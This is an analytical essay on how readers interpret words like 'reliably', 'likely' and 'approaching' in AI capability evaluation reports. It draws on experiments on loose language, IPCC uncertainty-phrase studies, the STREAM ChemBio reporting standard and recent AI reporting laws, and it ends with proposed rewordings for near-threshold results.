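"Straight" and "full" have a strict standard at the end of a scale, as "reliably" arguably does at 100%. Psychologists tested how loosely people apply such words in a series of online experiments with American adults. They asked participants, for instance, to pick "the straight line" from two pictures or reject both. One picture plainly didn't fit, and the other showed a line that was perfectly straight or a little, moderately or very squiggly. Other questions used "round", "clean", "empty", "full" and "closed".

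In the first experiment, the 198 participants in the analysis had no context. In the second, 351 participants first read a sentence that made precision either important or unimportant. The table gives the share who accepted the imperfect picture.

| Departure from the strict standard | No context | Precision unimportant | Precision important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 89% | 96% | 68% |
| Moderate | 50% | 78% | 35% |
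| Large | 18% | 50% | 14% |

Whether people accepted a departure depended heavily on its size and the context. But even when precision was important, about two thirds of people accepted a slight departure. The experimenters suggest that small approximations are so conventional that context can hardly remove them. If so, a writer can't count on readers to take "reliably" strictly just because the subject is serious.

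However, people can choose a picture without judging a sentence true. Someone asked for the straight line may pick the slightly squiggly one because the experimenter obviously wants that one. In a third experiment, 371 people judged whether a picture matched a short story, and the pattern was similar, though "matched" is also a loose standard.

Without context, participants also chose a perfect example faster than an imperfect one. In the third experiment, they saw the picture first and then read the sentence in stages. They read faster when the picture was exact, whether or not precision mattered. The experimenters conclude that the exact meaning is part of the word and that loosening it takes extra work. This is plausible, but a squiggly line is also harder to classify than a straight one, which might explain some of the delay.

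### The scale behind "likely"

The word "likely" may be a better guide to how readers understand "reliably", because writers use both in place of a percentage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. Its scale has seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). The IPCC chose these definitions, just as the evaluators chose an 80% threshold for "reliably", so the scale can be used to test whether readers adopt the definitions they are given.

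In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability it was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of numbers beside the probability phrase in every sentence.

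| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Participants disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Of the 65 people who saw only the sentences, two gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. Being able to look up the definition barely helped, since four of the 67 people in that group gave such a range. This is a demanding test, because someone who answers "85% to 95%" fails it. But Budescu and colleagues also looked at the best estimates alone, and 53% of those from the two groups without numbers in the sentences were outside the IPCC's range.

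Some of the errors may come from double negatives, which are easy to misread. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in "It is very unlikely that hot extremes ... will not continue to become more frequent". However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so double negatives probably don't explain all of the errors.

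A much larger survey, described in Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), had similar results. It had almost 11,000 valid responses across 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

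Arithmetic could explain part of this pull towards the middle. If the intended value is 95%, a reader can overshoot by only five points but undershoot by 95, so even random mistakes lower the average. Whatever the cause, we might expect readers to shift "cannot", which is at the end of the scale, further towards the middle than "reliably" at 80%. Some readers may take "the model cannot break into the program" to mean only that it probably won't.

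### What printing the numbers does

Putting the numbers in the sentence helped more than providing a table of definitions. In the Illinois experiment, it reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put some of the phrases in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. In the international survey, it doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases, according to Budescu's university, Fordham.

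These are real improvements, but 41% is still a lot of misreadings when the sentence states the answer. Some participants may have doubted the authors' confidence and adjusted for it, as people often do, though the instructions didn't ask them to. Others may have skipped the numbers.

Narrower ranges helped people answer more precisely. Of the two groups shown numbers, one saw the IPCC's full ranges and the other saw narrower ranges within them. In the first group, 22% of people's own ranges fitted the IPCC's definitions, compared with 39% in the second.

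Another remedy is to define the words as people already use them. Researchers used American answers to set the boundaries between phrases, then tested those boundaries against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, and 26% fitted the IPCC's. Many readers still disagreed with the new definitions, so no single set of boundaries would suit everyone.

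Organisations define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, on which the word means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and 60% to 90% for NATO. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research it reviewed unanimously criticises using such words without numbers.

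For the running example, this suggests that defining "reliably" in the methods section may do little to change how readers interpret the word, even if they read the definition. Their interpretations could also differ by far more than the four points between 76 and 80. The false sentence will still mislead readers who take "reliably" to mean at least 80%.

### The same probability, put differently

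People also disagree about these words for reasons that a fixed scale doesn't account for. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person might use "likely" for anything above 50% and another for anything above 75%. Several reviews suggest that each person is consistent, but other studies dispute this because context changes how people interpret a word. *Verbal probabilities* points out that the severity of a danger can affect the interpretation, so the same phrase may suggest different numbers for an infection and a death. Similarly, "The model may help with this task" could suggest one probability when the task is tidying a spreadsheet and another when it is building a weapon.

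Two phrases can also suggest the same probability but have different effects. "Unlikely" directs attention to the chance that something won't happen, whereas "a small probability" directs it to the chance that it will. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought there was less scientific consensus behind an outcome when it was described with negative wording, such as "unlikely". In a role-playing experiment that compared positive and negative wording, people given positive wording failed less often to take precautions that were needed, even though both kinds of wording conveyed similar probabilities.

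If readers of model reports respond in the same way, "it is unlikely that the model can break into the program" will prompt less caution than "there is a small chance that the model can break into the program". That would support the precautionary view's concern about which true sentence a writer emphasises.

### "A trend towards significance"

Medical researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment had no effect. When a result narrowly misses that threshold, with a p-value of 0.08 for example, some write that there was "a trend towards significance". The phrase suggests that the result was moving towards the threshold and would have reached it with a few more patients.

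Wood, Freemantle and colleagues argued in *Trap of trends to statistical significance* (2014) that this is misleading, because extra data often make a near-significant result less significant. We can see why with a short calculation. Suppose the data so far are our only guide to how well the treatment works, and the trial grows by a fraction f of its original size. The chance that the p-value gets worse is

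Φ(−z × (√(1 + f) − 1) / √f)

where z measures how far the result is from no effect in standard errors (1.75 for a p-value of 0.08) and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. With 10% more patients, there is a 39% chance that the p-value gets worse and only a 35% chance that it falls below 0.05. Even if the trial doubles in size, there is a 23% chance that the p-value gets worse.

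"Approaching the 80% threshold" has the same problem, and in one way it is worse. Doubling the size of a trial at least makes a significant result more likely than not, but doubling a test of 100 programs doesn't push the score towards 80%. More data bring the score closer to the model's true success rate, which may be above or below 80%. After a score of 76%, the model would need to repair at least 84 of the next 100 programs for the combined score to reach 80%. If we know nothing else about the model, the chance of that is about one in ten.

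A writer who says a model is "approaching" a threshold might mean that each new model scores higher than the last, but she would need to give the earlier scores to show that trend. Without them, a reader can't tell whether "approaching" describes a series of models or one score below the threshold.

### Do experts read more carefully?

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues tested whether specialists look past favourable wording. They collected cancer-trial abstracts whose conclusions made the treatment sound beneficial even though the main result wasn't statistically significant, which researchers call spin. They then rewrote each abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians, many of whom had published trials themselves, to read one abstract in either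 its original or rewritten form.

Clinicians who read the original wording rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 than those who read the other version (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero, but both versions described the same trial, so the effect comes from wording alone. Clinicians who read the original wording also rated the trial as less rigorous. They may have sensed that something was wrong with the abstract without fully discounting its conclusion.

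Boutron and colleagues didn't give the abstracts to patients, so we can't tell whether clinicians resisted the spin better than lay readers would have. The climate studies don't settle this either, because their findings about differences between readers don't concern expertise. In the Illinois experiment, sex, age and attitudes to the environment had no consistent effect on how people read the phrases. In a later nationally representative survey of Americans, people's readings varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, though printing the numbers helped whatever their views.

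The trial gives us a reason not to assume that engineers or policy advisers will notice when a summary of a near miss is too generous. They may be more likely than other people to open the results table, and the clinicians who read the spun abstracts were more interested in reading the full article. But busy experts also rely on summaries, and an overstated abstract has already influenced them by the time they decide whether to read on.

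### Which view fits the readers?

The strict view poorly predicts what readers believe. Most people accept small departures from a strict standard, and most don't adopt a defined scale even when they can look it up. This weakens the argument that a fixed definition lets readers infer the score from the word, because only the few who use the definition can do so. It doesn't refute the strict view itself, which is about when a sentence is true.

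The loose-talk view fits the findings on numbers and on words like "straight" quite well. People seem to start from an exact meaning, tolerate small gaps more than large ones, and tolerate less when precision matters. Kao and colleagues' model also supports Hoek's view that a loose reading depends on what the speaker is trying to say. But none of these experiments tested a sentence about meeting a threshold, the kind of sentence for which the loose-talk view is weakest.

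The contextual view explains "likely" better, since the word has no exact meaning to start from and people interpret it differently depending on the stakes. It doesn't explain as well why people who read the same sentence in the same experiment gave such different answers. Its defenders could say that each reader supplied her own context. That seems right, and we should expect the same when people read a model report alone.

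We don't know whether readers interpret "reliably" more like "straight" or more like "likely", but it would be easy to find out. Researchers could tell people that a model "reliably repairs software faults", adding a definition or a score for some of them, and ask how many of the next 100 programs they expect it to repair. Asking engineers, journalists and policy advisers the same questions could also show whether expertise makes a difference.

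## What reporting rules require, and how near misses can be worded

Nobody has tested how readers understand "reliably" in a model report, so writers have to work from standards and guidance drawn up without that evidence. Most of this guidance covers how to run a test and which details to publish. It gives less help with turning a score into a statement about what the model can do, which is the step that matters for a near miss.

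The most specific advice comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point if it includes only the minimum. The standard covers how well developers report their tests, so a report can score highly even if the tests or conclusions are badly flawed.

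### Deciding in advance what a score means

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain whether any score on a test would be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. For full credit, the report must give those scores, briefly justify them, and state whether the evaluators chose them before or after running the test. The developer loses no credit if the evaluators chose them afterwards and the report says so, although McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing them first.

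They call the strongest kinds of threshold "rule-in" and "rule-out" thresholds. A score above a rule-in threshold gives evaluators high confidence that the capability is present at a concerning level, and a score below a rule-out threshold gives them high confidence that it isn't. The two can be far apart, and many tests have only one. For example, a model that does badly on an easy test is probably weak at the skill, but doing well on it is little evidence that the model is strong.

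Having two thresholds changes what a near miss means. With a single threshold of 80, readers tend to take 79 as a failure and 80 as a success. If evaluators rule a capability in at 80 and out at 40, a model that scores 76 has narrowly missed being ruled in but is far from being ruled out. An accurate summary would say that the test didn't settle whether the model has the capability.

### What to write at 59% and at 61%

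McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with a hypothetical evaluation that uses a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluators registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. They chose 60% because science undergraduates with no special training score that much, and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only minor evidence for the capability and would require further testing.

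The example's explanation covers scores below and above 60% but not exactly 60%, which the table beneath it groups with the higher scores. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by writing "60% or more".

Scores of 59% and 61% are harder to deal with because they are almost equally strong evidence, but under the rule one counts strongly against the capability and the other slightly in favour of it. If the test has 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 68% for the first score and 51% to 70% for the second. The threshold is uncertain too, because it comes from testing a limited number of people. In another of the standard's invented examples, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of roughly 52% to 72%. If the undergraduates' average is that uncertain, their true average could be ten points away from 60%, and giving the model more questions wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

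A report shouldn't say that a model that scored 61% has expert-level troubleshooting skills, because the model did about as well as an undergraduate on a test that is easier than the real task. The report could say, "The model scored 61%, too high for us to rule out expert-level troubleshooting, so we are testing it further."

Under the registered rule, a developer whose model scored 59% could write that the test is strong evidence against the capability. A more careful sentence would be: "The model scored 59%, just below our rule-out threshold, but the difference is too small to rule out expert-level troubleshooting, so we are testing it further." This departs from the registered interpretation, but McCaslin and colleagues allow such a change if the report acknowledges it. The change is also easier to trust because it makes more work for the developer. Registering a guard band at the start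 would be better still. On a 100-question test, the evaluators could treat the capability as ruled out only at a score of 50 or lower, where the whole interval is below 60%.

Evaluators also need to specify which score they will compare with the threshold. In another example, a model averages 47.3% over several runs and gets 68.8% on its best one. McCaslin and colleagues' sample conclusion is that it can sometimes give expert-level responses, "though not reliably". Against the 60% threshold from the troubleshooting example, the average is low enough to rule out the capability, but the best run is not. With better scaffolding, more time and the best of five answers, the model's average rises to 63.7%, which is above that threshold.

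McCaslin and colleagues think that the average and the maximum will usually be the most informative figures, and that the maximum may deserve extra weight because one dangerous answer could do serious harm. But a model's best score tends to rise with the number of runs, so a threshold for the maximum means little unless the evaluators also fix the number of runs.

### What would have changed the conclusion

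Stein-Perlman complained that developers don't explain what result would have changed their minds. Under McCaslin and colleagues' criteria, a report must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

In their example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will move a model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these are true:

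- It beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- It greatly increases the threat in at least four of the scenarios that the developer tests internally.
- More than half of an expert panel think it needs the stricter safeguards.

Under a rule like this, a model can be a near miss in two ways. It can fall just short on one condition, for instance by raising novices' success by 29 points, or it can meet two conditions when three are required. A model that does both is one percentage point from the higher tier, yet it gets the same label as a model that meets none of the conditions. Readers need the result for each condition as well as the label to tell the two models apart.

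If a model is just below a threshold, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to say how long it expects the model to stay below it, since users often find ways to improve a model's performance after release. In their example, the developer predicts that users will get about 1.3 times the performance within three to four months, which would probably take the model over the threshold, so it begins the stricter monitoring on the day of release. Readers can check a prediction like that later, unlike the phrase "approaching the threshold". McCaslin and colleagues use "approaching" in one of their sample conclusions, but they follow it with a list of the evidence.

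People may also disagree about how to interpret a close result. The standard requires developers to mention notable disagreements. In its example, three members of an eight-person safety team objected to how the team had interpreted the risk. Readers who learn of such a disagreement will understand that the result was close, even if the label sounds definite.

### What developers reported in 2025

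*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two people graded the reporting independently, and all three researchers then settled any disagreements.

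Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were each satisfied in full by at least one report for some test, and another eight in part. No report satisfied any of the remaining seven, which included stating what would have falsified the conclusion. Reports usually satisfied far fewer criteria for any single test than these combined totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind managed at most 5 of 19 for any test.

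An example from Reed and colleagues shows how a missing detail can change a claim. OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models choose one answer to each question. When the test's designers used a harder version, in which models must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result could reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score models could get on the easier version. OpenAI's report mentioned the format, but not that it could hide an improvement.

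Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. One comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, "better than our previous model" and "at least as good as experts on most of our tests" would give readers very different ideas of the danger.

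The review is small, and all three reviewers had helped write the standard. The reports predate the standard, so they show what developers did without it, but they are too old to show what developers do now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already becoming more detailed, and Anthropic's later account of how close Mythos 5 came to the CB-2 threshold is an example.

### What government bodies advise

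In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Practice 3.3 covers reporting "qualified claims". According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, avoid overgeneralising, and report confidence intervals or standard errors. An international document from July 2026 still links to the January draft, which suggests that no final version had replaced it by then.

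Advice to qualify a claim is sound, but it doesn't tell a writer which qualification to add. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, recommends specifying whether a person will supervise the model, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. For a model that scores 76, a writer following this advice would describe repairs that an engineer checks, much as the contextual view recommends.

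Canada's guidance focuses more on what readers will conclude. ISED wants evaluators to explain what a test is for, which uses it applies to, and where the results may not generalise. It also wants them to disclose their relationship with the developer. That disclosure is particularly useful for a near miss, because a developer that describes its own score of 76 as "nearly 80" has an interest in how readers interpret the phrase.

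The July document, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers choosing, running and debugging automated tests, but explicitly leaves out how to interpret the results. It still has some bearing on wording, because *Best Practice* says evaluators should define precisely what they are measuring before they start and acknowledge what the test excludes. It notes that this limits the claims they can make afterwards. For example, evaluators who defined their subject as repairing small programs couldn't use the score to claim that the model repairs software in general.

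None of this guidance defines "reliably" or "can", or gives a rule for results just below a threshold. STREAM comes closest, but it too leaves the threshold and the wording to the developer.

### False statements and misleading ones

Some laws now apply to what developers say about dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

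The law therefore covers both false and misleading statements about a near miss. Suppose a model breaks into 76 of 100 protected programs and its developer writes, "The model scored below our danger threshold of 80." This is true, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the model is safely below the threshold, which a test of that size can't show. A report that rounds 79.6% up to 80% is false but unlikely to mislead.

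The word "materially" makes the rule depend partly on readers' purposes, as the loose-talk view does. In law, a false statement is generally material if it could affect the decision of a reasonable person relying on it. Rounding 79.6 to 80 would rarely do that in a general description, but it might if stricter safeguards begin at 80. It is hard to predict how a court would treat a particular near miss, but a developer should find it easier to show that its wording was reasonable if it fixed its threshold in advance and published the score with its uncertainty.

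SB 53's rule on statements wouldn't cover "the model reliably repairs software faults" as an advertisement for a coding tool, because that claim isn't about catastrophic risk, but ordinary laws against deceptive advertising might. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is also about severe risks. The version that legislators passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. A rule about omissions would be especially relevant to near misses, because a true sentence about a score often misleads by leaving out the uncertainty.

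The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define measurable levels of risk and include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, so it covers more than a guard band based on sampling error. In their model reports to the EU's AI Office, companies justify their decisions, describe the margin, and give foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement resembles STREAM's criterion on falsification. The network's *Best Practice* notes that an appendix to the code also requires tests to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test.

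Under such a code, a developer could not easily justify treating a score of 76 as acceptable only because the danger threshold is 80. It would have to explain why a four-point margin covers everything the test might have missed. But the code is mainly about the decision and the evidence for it, so a company could comply and still write a misleading sentence in a press release.

### Rigid rules and ways around them

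Strict reporting rules can suit a young science poorly, because a developer might register a threshold of 60% and then discover that a third of the questions were irrelevant. Reed and colleagues accept that some companies prefer to weigh all the evidence together. They recommend registering an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, without promising to act on those results. Readers could then see when the developer had changed its mind, and the developer could still respond to new information. But a developer that offers a plausible reason can abandon an indicative threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient.

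STREAM handles its own near misses in a way that model reports could copy. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion. They still award half points, because partial information is useful to readers and they want to recognise honest efforts. A report that falls short therefore gets a score that shows by how much.

Developers can also game reporting rules, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage this. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by asking for concrete facts, such as the qualifications of the people who wrote the questions. But their standard doesn't grade the quality of a threshold. A developer could announce that any score below 95% rules out a capability, add a short justification, and get full credit for a threshold that hardly any model would reach. Outside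 experts would have to notice that the threshold was absurd, though under the standard they would at least have the number to object to.

Legal penalties might encourage vague wording. "The model's success rate is below 80%" is much easier to prove false than "we cannot rule out this capability", so a cautious lawyer may prefer the vaguer statement, even though the other is more useful. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce this pressure, but probably won't remove it.

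### Five sentences, rewritten

The revised sentences below combine the guidance with arguments from earlier sections, and the last column shows what comes from each. No standard prescribes this wording. The results are invented, except for the headline, which is based on METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Result | Original sentence | Revised sentence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 of 100 repairs, threshold 80% | "The model reliably repairs software faults." | "The model repaired 76 of 100 programs, short of the 80% we require for 'reliably'. The test is too small to show whether it would repair 80% of similar programs (95% interval 67% to 83%)." | ISED on intervals, NIST on similar questions. Synthesis: stating the shortfall before the uncertainty. |
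| 760 of 1,000 repairs, threshold 80% | "The model is approaching our threshold for reliability." | "The model repaired 760 of 1,000 programs (95% interval 73% to 79%). It would probably repair slightly less than 80% of similar programs." | The same two sources. Synthesis: dropping "approaching", because one score can't show a trend. |
| 76 of 100 break-ins, danger threshold 80% | "The model is below our danger threshold." | "The model broke into 76 of 100 protected programs. Our danger threshold is 80%, and this test does not show that the model is below it, so we are applying the stricter safeguards." | McCaslin and colleagues on connecting results to actions. Synthesis: reporting the finding and the precaution separately. |
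| 0 of 50 break-ins | "The model cannot break into the program." | "The model failed in all 50 attempts to break into the program, with a debugger and with its refusals switched off. Its success rate under these conditions could still be as high as 6%." | McCaslin and colleagues on describing elicitation. Synthesis: adding the upper bound to the sentence. |
| 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes | "AI can now do five hours of programming" | "AI model succeeds half the time on five-hour programming tasks" | The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* on not treating capability as reliability. Synthesis: putting the success rate in the headline. |

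The first two rows have the same score but support different claims because the second test is ten times as large. Neither revised sentence contains "nearly", which would be true of both results but would hide the difference between them.

The test is equally inconclusive in the first and third rows, but the revised sentences lead readers towards opposite kinds of caution. The sentence about safeguards is accurate only if the developer has applied them. If it hasn't, the writer should replace that clause with what the developer plans to do.

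The fourth revision still omits who ran the test, how long they spent on it, and whether the attempts were independent. The 6% figure depends on that independence. A writer with room for another sentence should probably use it to describe the evaluators' skill and effort.

The most obvious drawback of the first revision is its length. It uses 35 words to replace six, and a report with dozens of results written this way would be tiring to read. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many of their criteria in a few sentences, but a summary may not have room even for those. A shorter version is "The model repaired 76 of 100 programs, just short of our 80% threshold." This omits the interval, which the writer can give in the body of the report, but it gives readers both the score and the threshold in 13 words. If a journalist quotes only the first half, her readers still learn the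 score, though not the threshold.

Headlines have the least room, but the revised one is only two words longer than the original. Few readers would mind that it rounds 4 hours 49 minutes up to five hours, but leaving out "half the time" would be much harder to excuse.
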